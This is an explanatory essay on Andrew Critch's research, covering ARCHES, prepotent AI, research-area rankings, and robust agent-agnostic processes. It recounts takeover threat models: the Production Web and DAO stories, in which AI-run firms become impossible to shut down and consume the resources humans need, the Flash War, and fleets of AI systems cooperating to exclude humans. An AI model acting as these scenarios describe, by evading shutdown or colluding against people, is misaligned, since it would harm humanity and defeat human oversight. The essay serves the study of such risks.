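# Andrew Critch's move from single-agent alignment to multipolar AI risk

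## Critch's early work and the terms of the question

Andrew Critch is a mathematician and AI safety researcher who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and then at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. From 2020 he argued that getting one AI system to do what one person or institution wants will not by itself keep humanity alive, because catastrophe can also come from interactions among many AI systems, companies and states. Until then, most technical research on catastrophic AI risk, including some of Critch's own, had concentrated on the case of one person and one system.

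### Terms

Critch uses the word "alignment" narrowly. His November 2020 essay, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, defines AI alignment as getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants (intent alignment) or to succeed in doing it (impact alignment). A travel assistant that looks for the flight its user asked for, but books the wrong day because of an error in the airline's calendar, is intent-aligned but not impact-aligned.

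Other people use "alignment" much more broadly, to mean making AI technology as a whole serve human values. Critch thought that goal important and suggested calling it "civilizational alignment" or something similar. His own usage had been looser a few months earlier. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report on research directions by Critch and Krueger (2020), allowed for alignment with humanity as a whole. The choice of meaning matters because "alignment is not enough" is false almost by definition on the widest reading.

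The November essay defines existential safety as preventing AI technology from posing risks as morally grave as human extinction. Existential safety concerns what happens to everyone, including people whom no system serves, while alignment describes how a system relates to whoever it serves.

A stakeholder is a person an AI system acts for, or an institution united enough that the system can treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger concede that determining when a real institution meets that condition is an open research question. A company whose board and engineers disagree about what their system is for may be several stakeholders.

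Critch and Krueger describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and they sort cases of delegation by counting the humans first and the systems second:

- **Single/single:** one person asks one assistant program to plan a holiday.
- **Single/multi:** a shopkeeper uses one system to set prices, another to reorder stock and a third to answer customers.
- **Multi/single:** an office team shares one assistant that manages everybody's calendar.
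- **Multi/multi:** thousands of drivers follow route advice from competing navigation apps, and the apps' combined advice decides where the traffic jams form.

A future is unipolar if one AI-enabled power dominates it, and multipolar if several such powers coexist. The distinction does not depend on the number of AI systems. A future in which a single world government ran a million of them would still be unipolar.

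### From loss of control to cooperating programs

In a later essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, Critch writes that he began to focus on extinction through loss of control of AI in 2010, when he was a doctoral student in mathematics. His interest in machine learning led him from pure algebraic geometry into statistics in autumn 2011. Around the same time, he helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. He joined MIRI in 2015 after a year as an algorithmic stock trader.

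At MIRI, Critch co-wrote the 2016 agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Patrick LaVictoire. It deals with how to get a single, very capable learning system to pursue what its operators intend. But in the same year he published a paper about what happens when two systems interact.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. In Critch's version, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores one point more whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that rational players who meet only once will both defect.

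Access to source code changes this, because a program can make its move depend on how its opponent works. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies do well together, but if a harmless comment is added to one program's code, the other will defect against it.

Critch's example, FairBot, uses a less strict test. It searches for a mathematical proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

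When FairBot plays against FairBot, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. Each program seems to have to wait for the other to commit, which would make both searches run out and both programs defect. Critch reported that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got the outcome wrong at first.

The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Anyone who reads the code can prove that if this statement has a short enough proof, it is true, because the program will find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Cooperation can therefore be proved rather than assumed. The classical theorem ignores the length of proofs, though, and real programs have limited time and memory.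 Critch's new contribution was a version of the theorem that accounts for length.

The result covers any two programs that will each cooperate if given a proof that the other will cooperate, even if one is written in Python and the other in C++. An opponent also can't exploit a FairBot, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

These conditions are severe. Each program needs the other's true and complete code, and the paper's example of a large *k* is 10<sup>100</sup>, far beyond any physical computer. Critch offered the case as a simple starting point, comparing it to the small games with which Thomas Schelling began his study of nuclear deterrence. He warned that classical intuitions about how groups of such programs will behave "may miss the mark entirely". The model also includes no people, so the theorem does not show whether anyone else would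 benefit from the programs' cooperation. Critch addressed that question in the November 2020 essay, warning that fleets of machines might learn to cooperate with one another to the exclusion of humans.

### One system with several masters

Critch moved to the Berkeley center in 2017, and his models began to include people. That January he had circulated a sole-authored draft, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which cites both the FairBot paper and a model of AI development races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. By November he had a version with Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who leads the center. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked how one AI system should act for several people who want different things and expect different things to happen.

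Critch and Russell looked for plans that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, judged by each person's own beliefs. When everyone's beliefs agree, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the system should give each person's preferences a fixed weight and maximize the weighted sum. Critch and Russell showed that fixed weights fail when beliefs differ.

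In their example, Alice and Bob are sharing a cake. Each values half of it at 20 and the whole at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that always halves the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights can offer it.

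The general theorem describes what the system has to maximize instead. For two people, in simplified notation, it is

$$w_1 \cdot P_1(\text{observations}) \cdot E_1[U_1] \; + \; w_2 \cdot P_2(\text{observations}) \cdot E_2[U_2]$$

Here *w* is a person's starting weight, *P* is the probability that their beliefs gave to what the system has since observed, and *E*[*U*] is how good they expect an action to be for them. The new factor is *P*, through which a person who expected the observations more strongly gains influence over everything the system does afterwards.

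Two people who start with equal weights and disagree about the weather make the effect easy to see. One gives rain a probability of 80%, the other 20%. It rains. Multiply each weight by the matching probability:

$$0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4 \qquad\qquad 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

The weights are now 4 to 1. If both people repeat their forecasts and it rains again, the weights become 16 to 1, and after ten rainy days in a row they reach about a million to 1. A dry day would move them back by a factor of four. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising the probabilities of rival hypotheses, but here it changes each person's share of the system's service.

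The plan attracts both parties because each is confident that the other is wrong. Before the first day, the believer in rain expects to hold 80% of the weight with probability 0.8 and 20% with probability 0.2, which averages to 68%. The believer in dry weather makes the same calculation and also arrives at 68%, though they cannot both be right.

The theorem covers only plans that, as the parties see it, leave no further mutual gain available. A group might be content with other plans, such as Alice and Bob halving the cake. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2020), Critch explained why he cared about the plans the theorem covers. Neither side in a negotiation knows exactly how good the other's alternative is if the talks fail, so a plan that is needlessly poor for one side raises the chance that this side walks out. For two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system, walking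 out could mean that each builds its own.

### What it means to align a system with a group

The result is a problem for treating "what the group wants" as a fixed target for aligning an AI system. A system could serve two countries equally when they switch it on and almost ignore one of them ten years later, while working correctly and following a plan that both had approved. The theorem also does not specify the starting weights, which the parties have to settle by some other means, such as bargaining or a principle of fairness.

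Critch did not recommend the scheme. He told Filan that he considered the theorem partly a negative result, and that the most likely way for the paper to do harm was for somebody to simply implement the formula, so that people with mistaken beliefs signed away their influence without realizing it. He saw a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, since the bets that bring people into an agreement also punish those who were misinformed when they joined. When Filan cited the stock market as an institution that already rewards people for what they know, Critch, a former trader, replied that one of its problems is that it "just heaps resources" on people who predict it well. He hoped for mechanisms that would let the parties share information first, but admitted he had no theorem for the right balance.

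Critch and Russell's model has the parties choose a plan and then step back, but real principals stay around, a difficulty they mention only briefly. A government whose weight has shrunk to almost nothing has a strong reason to cancel the agreement, and if the others foresee this, the original promise is worth less to them. The paper also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs, know that the others know, and still disagree. When Filan raised Robert Aumann's theorem on disagreement, which relies on a similar assumption, Critch called the assumption very unrealistic, because people who think they have located their disagreement have usually misunderstood each other somewhere. The 4 to 1 therefore isolates one pressure on such agreements, present whenever parties with different expectations bargain hard, and doesn't forecast how a real treaty would go.

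### What was new in 2020

By 2017, Critch had written about systems that deal with each other and about a system with several masters. He said he pursued the second line of work to avert an arms race between nations over AI. In 2020, he gave such problems higher priority. *Servant of Many Masters* describes alignment with a single principal as already very difficult and warns against overlooking that difficulty. ARCHES, three years later, claims that a working single/single system will soon lead to many stakeholders and many systems. In the November essay, which ranks research areas by usefulness, Critch attributed about half of his motivation for writing to the concern that progress on single/single alignment would be inadequate for existential safety, though he still called such work a good first step. The Future of Life Institute interviewed him about ARCHES and summarized his view that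 existential risk would most likely come from side effects of competition among multiple AIs and their stakeholders.

The 2017 paper describes an arms race in which each nation has too little time to make its own system safe and aligned, so the danger still comes from a system that fails its owner. ARCHES also includes catastrophes that arise from the combined behaviour of many systems, even if none of them fails its owner.

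## ARCHES and the claim that alignment research is not enough

Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing human extinction. They asked how AI could cause it and what research might help prevent it, but did not try to prove that extinction was likely. They began with a weaker kind of AI than the superintelligence discussed in much of the earlier writing on the subject.

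### Prepotent AI

ARCHES calls an AI system prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, agriculture and industry included, and if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change. The system still counts as prepotent if everyone agrees that the change must stop but nobody can stop it, or if people can steer the change but not end it.

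The word "system" covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or come from the same maker. Thousands of programs belonging to rival firms could together form one prepotent system, even if each would be easy to switch off on its own.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger think much narrower abilities could be enough for prepotence. A system might outperform the world's scientists and engineers, copy itself faster than people could respond, or talk nations into giving up control of their resources. They compare self-copying to a virus, which can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. In *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations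 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), the Center for Human-Compatible AI described prepotence as likely to come before superintelligence.

The definition also requires fewer assumptions about the system, because it depends only on effects. When Bostrom argues that nobody could stop a superintelligence, he treats it as something close to a rational agent with goals. But prepotence is hard to test for, because a developer can't safely find out by experiment that nobody is able to stop a system. Critch and Krueger list unrecognized prepotence as a risk, and think that avoiding it would take a rigorous scientific theory.

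### Human fragility

Humanity could lose control of the Earth and still survive, so Critch and Krueger use what they call the human fragility argument to connect loss of control to extinction. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system would by definition cause global changes that nobody could stop, and many kinds of change would push one of these conditions out of range if they went on long enough. Each route to extinction may be unlikely, but there are many of them. They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly kill a human visitor.

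The comparison works only if nobody has tried to make the system safe. Developers don't pick systems at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort people make together, though they don't say how much would be enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow expected catastrophic failures in any technology that is complex and tightly coupled, but other researchers have studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control systems that ran hazardous operations for decades with very few failures. The argument therefore supports only the claim that prepotent AI would probably kill everyone if built without care. It gives no probability for prepotent AI built with care. Critch and Krueger also wonder why anyone would take the risk when AI that humans can still stop could be highly beneficial.

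### From one system to many

So far the argument would fit a single runaway machine. Suppose instead that a company builds a powerful system that reliably does what the company wants. Under the multiplicity thesis, this tidy arrangement of one stakeholder and one system will soon come under pressure from four directions:

- Outsiders will want to own or control part of something so consequential.
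- The creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question.
- The creators can make money by selling copies.
- Rival research groups, having seen what is possible, will want to replicate it.

Outsiders and quarrelling creators add stakeholders, while sales and imitation add systems.

The thesis is only that these incentives will probably exist. A company might resist them, or a government might seize the system and keep it secret. Critch returned to these possibilities in his November 2020 essay. He expected a company that hoarded such a capability to look antisocial and upset political elites, while one that sold it would gain money and information. He admitted he could be wrong and welcomed research on the case where one group keeps the technology.

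Having many AI systems need not lead to disaster. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which people with well-behaved AI systems could coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. A community of engineers with no formal hierarchy settled the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus and running code".

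The pessimistic view also has precedents. On 6 May 2010, the trading algorithms of competing firms contributed to a "flash crash" in the American stock market. In the First World War, armies faced machine guns and mustard gas with tactics not yet adapted to them. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of humanity can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might accelerate too.

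These precedents differ in how much time people had and whether they could recover. The ozone treaty dealt with a slow harm. After the flash crash, share prices regained most of their losses the same afternoon. Critch and Krueger note that society usually learns from releasing a technology too early, but could not learn from an error that killed everyone. They decline to predict which view will prove right, and offer what they call a value judgement that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers.

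### Disasters that no single team causes

Critch and Krueger divide the ways humanity might deploy a fatal AI technology into five types, based on what its developers knew and intended. They add four social conditions, such as development races, that make such a deployment more likely. Two of these nine categories are most relevant to whether alignment is enough.

In type 1a, no single team is responsible for the fatal technology. Group A runs a powerful system that manages machine-learning development but lacks one key ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger compare the incentives to those behind carbon emissions and warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution" in this way.

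A sceptic could reply that a well-aligned system would have consulted Group A before taking on a dangerous new ability. Type 2b, the economic displacement of humans, separates alignment from existential safety more clearly. In this scenario, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Other automated firms move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, until the machines can sustain and expand an economy without humans. People then have nothing to trade that the machine economy needs, and they lose their influence over it. Its resource use and waste threaten their survival, unless the leading firms coordinate to protect people for reasons other than profit.

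Unemployment alone would not have this result. Critch and Krueger think it would be bleak for machines to do most of the trading and consuming, but not yet a threat to human survival. The danger begins when the machine economy can run without people. Critch's later story of the Production Web develops this scenario.

### The 29 research directions

ARCHES contains 29 research directions: 12 on single/single delegation, 8 on single/multi, 5 on multi/single and 4 on multi/multi. The first two groups, 20 directions in total, still concern one stakeholder. Critch and Krueger describe alignment as the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society, because people who can't get one system to serve one person are unlikely to manage the harder cases.

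ARCHES distinguishes the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A breakthrough in single/single delegation should help researchers who study many systems and many stakeholders. But it could do harm if it leads companies to release many systems before anyone understands how they will interact.

Each direction comes with a warning about side effects, and some directions conflict. Direction 21 would keep a committee's discussions private from the AI system it oversees, while Direction 22 would have the system model those discussions to serve the committee better. Critch and Krueger explicitly avoid arguing for any order of priority.

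Early readers took more interest in the framework than in the directions. Issue 103 of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, highlighted ARCHES but left the directions out of its summary, partly for length, according to a comment in the LessWrong thread *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. In October 2020, the blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* discussed the distinction between safety and existential safety, pointing out that engineers could make self-driving cars safe and humanity could still go extinct from the combined side effects of many AI systems.

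### The November 2020 scores

Five months after ARCHES, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, did rank fields of research. He scored ten existing areas and called the scores "entirely subjective". He also said that he had written with essentially no deference to other researchers' judgement. Five of the ten show the pattern:

| Research area | What researchers study | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
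|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | How AI can learn what people want | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How several AI agents learn together by trial and error | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions, such as voting | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | How to make AI reasoning understandable to people | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
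| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

The helpfulness score accounts for harmful uses of the research as well as good ones. Critch judged neglect by comparing a field's technical progress with how much he thought was necessary, so a popular field can still be neglected.

Critch's scores depended more on who would pay for the work and what they would do with it than on the number of people involved. Interpretability ties for the highest score, even though he classed it as single/single research.

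He ranked preference learning so low for two main reasons. Companies will pay for it anyway, since they need to model customers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. Progress in it also speeds up deployment, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. Critch made the same argument about deployment for alignment research as a whole, which he called "generally unhelpful to existential safety", though he thought researchers could learn a good deal from it.

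The two reasons partly weaken each other. If companies will do the work regardless, an extra researcher adds little benefit but also does little to speed up deployment. Together, the reasons make a better case for working on something else than for thinking alignment research does harm.

### Governance demand

Critch's alternative was research that prepares for regulation. He used "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure for AI technology to have, or avoid, some effect on society, such as a demand that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. Companies can resist a proposed rule by claiming that nobody knows how to comply with it. That claim is harder to maintain when the necessary algorithm is one year of research away than when it is ten years away, and hardest when it already exists.

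Critch therefore wanted computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions. He thought this was the most important work they could do for existential safety, as long as they did not exaggerate how complete their solutions were.

The high scores in the table follow from this idea. Interpretability could help rival companies and countries understand one another's systems well enough to make agreements about them. Computational social choice would matter after what Critch called the "alignment revolution", when companies sell AI systems that each serve their own user. He expected events to move too fast for humans to monitor, so society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. On accountability, he compared technology companies with drug companies, which need authorization, safety protocols and outside audits to develop synthetic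 viruses. He wrote that in 2020 virtually no public rules restricted what algorithms a technology company could develop in its own laboratory.

That comparison also suggests an objection. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, pointed out in the comments that regulators already require such companies to document their development and testing, and can keep a product off the market if the process is not good enough. Governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI without waiting for new algorithms. Holtman's example shows that a lack of technical methods is not always what prevents regulation, though it doesn't show that technical research is useless to regulators.

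Daniel Filan objected that Critch seemed to assume that demands for governance are generally good. Established companies sometimes capture their regulators, and people who know little about an activity sometimes write its rules. Critch replied that he valued Europe's data protection law, which he had praised in the essay, because it began a process in which governments decide what technology companies may do with people's data. He agreed that researchers should support the demands that are legitimate.

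### Objections to the ranking

Paul Christiano, the lead author of a preference-learning paper on Critch's reading list, questioned the claim about deployment. Critch's scores make sense if a company releases a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Better research then brings the release forward without making the released product more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might release a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If reliability became easier to achieve, the company might release a product with 7 for reliability and 3 for speed instead of 5 for each. Critch answered that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data, and the answer probably varies by product.

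Christiano also described a more direct benefit of alignment research, which is that it helps developers control what their AI systems try to do. That control reduces the danger that systems will try to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if the systems are much more competent than people. A commenter called Nisan added that companies might release AI with "slipshod alignment", good enough to pass an internal review but not to prevent a catastrophe.

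Some of Critch's own arithmetic helps the case for better single systems. Imagine that people delegate a task to an AI system a million times, and that any one of those decisions could end in catastrophe. If each is safe with probability 99.99994%, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all of them are safe is only

$$0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.55$$

Critch used the figure to argue for studying the building blocks of a society full of AI agents. Christiano observed that testing whether a property will still hold after deployment is more or less the goal of robustness research, which Critch had scored at 1/10.

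Christiano also asked what would go wrong once single/single alignment worked. He suggested that firms and governments could use aligned AI through their existing structures, and that AI systems could represent individuals in markets or democracies. He agreed that institutions needed improving, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch replied in 2021 that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not automatically make society healthier. He wanted systems whose structure made them transparent and visibly fair to the rest of society. He attributed the largest share of his estimated extinction risk to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. The two continued the argument under Critch's next essay.

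Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, used Critch's idea of governance demand to argue that Critch had scored preference learning too low. He expected most demands to be vague phrases in ordinary language, such as "be fair". To meet one, researchers have to identify which behaviour satisfies it, train a system to behave that way and check that it still does so in new situations. The training step uses methods very close to preference learning. Shah's objection is hard to answer from within Critch's framework, because Shah accepts Critch's goal and disputes only which tools serve it.

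Before the essay appeared, Shah had compared how large the risks were in an issue of the Alignment Newsletter on Critch's podcast interview about ARCHES. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed intent alignment at 10% if people worried about humanity's long-term future did nothing about it, and was inclined to give a similar figure for the dangers Critch emphasized. Critch thought the multi/multi dangers far more likely. Shah disagreed because governments, regulators and security agencies already try to prevent such failures. He acknowledged that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this research, put perhaps 10 to 100 times more effort into intent alignment than into governance and multi/multi problems. But he expected the same amount of work to achieve more in alignment, and was unsure which area to recommend to people with technical skills.

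Krueger, Critch's co-author, said in the discussion that he did not expect economic incentives to solve single/single alignment "well-enough, soon enough". Shah replied that his 10% came from this possibility. Krueger doubted that institutions could keep up with rapid technological change, and cited climate change as a present failure. Shah cited working roads and water supplies and the absence of nuclear war, though he conceded that climate change counted somewhat against him. The 1/10 score for preference learning largely depends on the assumption that companies will solve alignment unaided, though ARCHES as a whole does not.

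### The forecasts so far

In a note to the essay, Critch recalled deciding in 2011 that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research. He now had "a similar feeling of worry" that preference learning and alignment would take off in the 2020s and 2030s and create a need for work on how AI systems fit into society.

Critch's prediction about preference learning proved right within two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having trained it partly on people's rankings of alternative answers, and other leading developers adopted similar methods. The technique descends from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on Critch's reading list. Its commercial success supports his claim that companies would pay for this research. It doesn't show that the field will no longer be neglected by 2030, because his measure compares progress with need, and a method that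 sells may still be inadequate to prevent a catastrophe.

The forecast for multi-agent reinforcement learning also runs to 2030. Critch expected the field to grow because agents that learn alongside one another keep creating new problems for each other, which makes them useful for training. The number of products that combine several AI agents is a poor test of this forecast, since a developer can train each agent separately and connect them afterwards. A score of zero may also have been easy to reach, because Critch saw little use for most of the field in preventing extinction and so may not have thought it needed much more progress.

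## Robust agent-agnostic processes and the Production Web

In November 2020, Critch ranked fields of research but did not describe how multiple AI systems might together kill everyone. Four months later, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), he told several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine causing it. He asked readers to focus less on the characters than on what the stories have in common, which he called a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP.

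### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, but different people may be in front at different times, and the group still arrives.

Suppose you want to keep one of them, Ana, away from that restaurant. You could argue with Ana alone, but she will want to rejoin her friends when she sees them walking on. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else. Similarly, Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop a dangerous process, and may even be harder than changing the social structure that keeps the process going. Changing that structure is still harder than the analogy suggests, because rival companies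 and states have far more at stake than friends choosing a restaurant, and much weaker ways of reaching agreement.

Critch reasons that a process that survives interference probably contains a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does with temperature. On the walk, the loop is the wish to stay together. In an economy, Critch points to competitive pressure to produce. A firm that works more slowly than its rivals loses business until it speeds up or closes. Nobody has to intend the overall result. Someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will tend to replace people, even without knowing which firm or profession will go first.

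Critch advises against defining such a process as an agent, because he expects that to cause more confusion than insight. He wants readers to look for causes other than the usual agents, and adding another agent would defeat the purpose. The process does resemble an agent, since it keeps heading in one direction and uses people and firms as its parts. For readers who want a definition, he sketches one under which the process would have to cut across the boundaries of its "host" agents and keep working when someone interferes with one of them.

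### The Production Web

The main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that make little use of it fall behind.

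The most automated companies also close deals fastest. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Eventually this group, the Production Web, can run without outside input. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, the human workers at most of these companies leave with generous retirement packages, and machines take their place.

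People get an abundance of cheap goods. Each company roughly aims to maximize production in its industry, though its true objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks that developers trained early in the boom. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts offer little help because they judge antitrust cases by whether consumers are worse off, and prices have never been lower.

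By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humans die out.

Critch then retells the story with different agents performing some of the steps:

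| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose jobs go first | Managers' | Engineers' | Managers' |
| Banks | Companies bypass them | Companies bypass them | Some automate and keep the business |
| Governments | Lose track of the companies | Lose track of the companies | Demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract companies |
| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

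In every version, competition rewards whoever automates, and control passes from people to machines. Version 1c adds competition between countries. Those with loose rules boom, so those with strict rules must relax them or decline. When citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments find no way to carry it out short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

The three versions illustrate the concept but are not evidence for it, because Critch gave them all the same ending. He suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the market forces behind them realistic. The ending is robust to how and when banks and governments fall behind, but it requires all of them to do so eventually. If enough governments agreed on the same strict rules and enforced them early, no version would reach that ending.

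### Faster stories

In version 1d, a company releases free bargaining software to promote a new digital currency. Developers use the software to launch decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are online businesses that run themselves. By day 150 the DAOs have deals with almost every major company, and they later win over the public with free houses and food. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and humans lose the same vital resources as before.

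The Flash War involves two countries, each with an AI system that monitors the other's weapons and a policy of answering any attack with annihilation. In both variants of the story, one system malfunctions and everyone dies. In one, the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other, human officers see a false alarm and follow their instructions. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would help, but he considers deterring threats with threats an essential cause too.

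The variant with human officers exposes a weakness in the idea, because the outcome of a process can depend on who carries out one step even when it doesn't matter who carries out most of the others. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite warning of incoming American missiles, judged it to be false and reported it as a malfunction. He was right, and another officer might have passed the alarm on.

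### Two complementary remedies

Someone looking back on the Production Web could blame either the combined behaviour of many agents or the competitive pressure that gradually excluded humans. Critch regards these explanations as compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. An agent-focused remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against marginalizing or killing people. An agent-agnostic remedy is to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for agents to deal with one another. In the Flash War, that could mean a trusted de-escalation procedure.

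Critch calls both kinds of remedy valuable and "arguably necessary". He leaves open how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry and what the people in it would need to see before accepting a new arrangement as more cooperative.

The agent-agnostic remedy also includes building good processes, since a RAAP can protect people as well as harm them. Critch endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a market-like competition to find regulatory solutions, which might keep pace with AI development. He also recommends studying the organizations that ran aircraft carriers and nuclear plants safely for decades, with safety routines that are also control loops.

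### What Critch added to earlier ideas

Critch credits earlier writers with much of this. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had asked who perpetuates a system that everyone hates, and answered with a god, "Moloch", rather than anyone in the system. Alexander also coined "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values, which broadly describes the Production Web. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had written about "structural risk", which arises from the relationships between parties, such as distrust between two nuclear powers.

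Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is more specific than "Moloch", which is a name for a predicament. He claims that the steps of a harmful process can pass from one agent to another without changing the outcome, and he asks what control loop keeps the process going. Anyone who calls something a RAAP therefore has to say which agents could be swapped and what would bring the process back on course after a disturbance.

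He hoped technical researchers would take up these questions. He thought social scientists and humanities scholars were doing most of the work on such processes, while technical researchers studying extinction risk paid the processes too little attention. He recommended multi-agent reinforcement learning as a promising place to start, although four months earlier he had rated the field only 2/10 for helpfulness. The two judgements are consistent if the field is a good place to learn about group behaviour but most of its results do little to prevent extinction.

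### Objections to the concept

LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, later invited reviews of its posts from 2021. In a review reprinted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Adam Shimi called the essay one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, because it shows that a catastrophe doesn't require one agent to take over the world. Shimi had asked every person he mentored in alignment to study it.

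Shimi also found some of its assumptions unconvincing, especially the assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a firm that automates too much. He expected that more detailed scenarios could account for most of these factors.

The force of the objection depends on whether inefficiency delays the process or blocks it. If slow firms eventually lose, their survival only delays the process, though regulators could use the extra time. If some firms can stay slow indefinitely, perhaps because a government protects them, the control loop has gaps. Critch's essay cites policy research that found races to the top and the middle as well as to the bottom. Competition is likely to work differently across industries, so the strength of the pressure has to be measured in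 each one.

Jonathan Uesato welcomed the essay but asked for an investigation of just one RAAP, covering its causes, the evidence that it exists, and how it contributes to different threats. Without such evidence, the concept is too easy to apply after the fact, because an observer can find some pressure behind almost any bad outcome.

Researchers could test the idea directly by letting a population of AI agents trade until a stable pattern emerged, then replacing them one at a time with agents built on other models to see whether the pattern persisted. In a second population, they could weaken the supposed control loop without changing the agents. The two main works that developed Critch's themes, published in 2023 and 2025, report no such experiment and rely on argument and historical comparison.

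Another commenter agreed that Critch had identified real problems unrelated to agency, but thought that the biggest dangers come from agents and that the essay distracted from them. Others objected that the systems in the stories are simply misaligned.

### TASRA: who is accountable?

Two years later, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, put the Production Web into a classification of the ways AI could harm a whole society. They borrowed a method from safety engineering in which each question splits the remaining cases, so that the final categories leave nothing out. Their questions concern accountability:

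1. **Diffusion of responsibility:** no unified group is primarily accountable for the technology.
2. **Bigger than expected:** the creators did not foresee a major impact.
3. **Worse than expected:** they foresaw a major impact but no substantial risk of harm.
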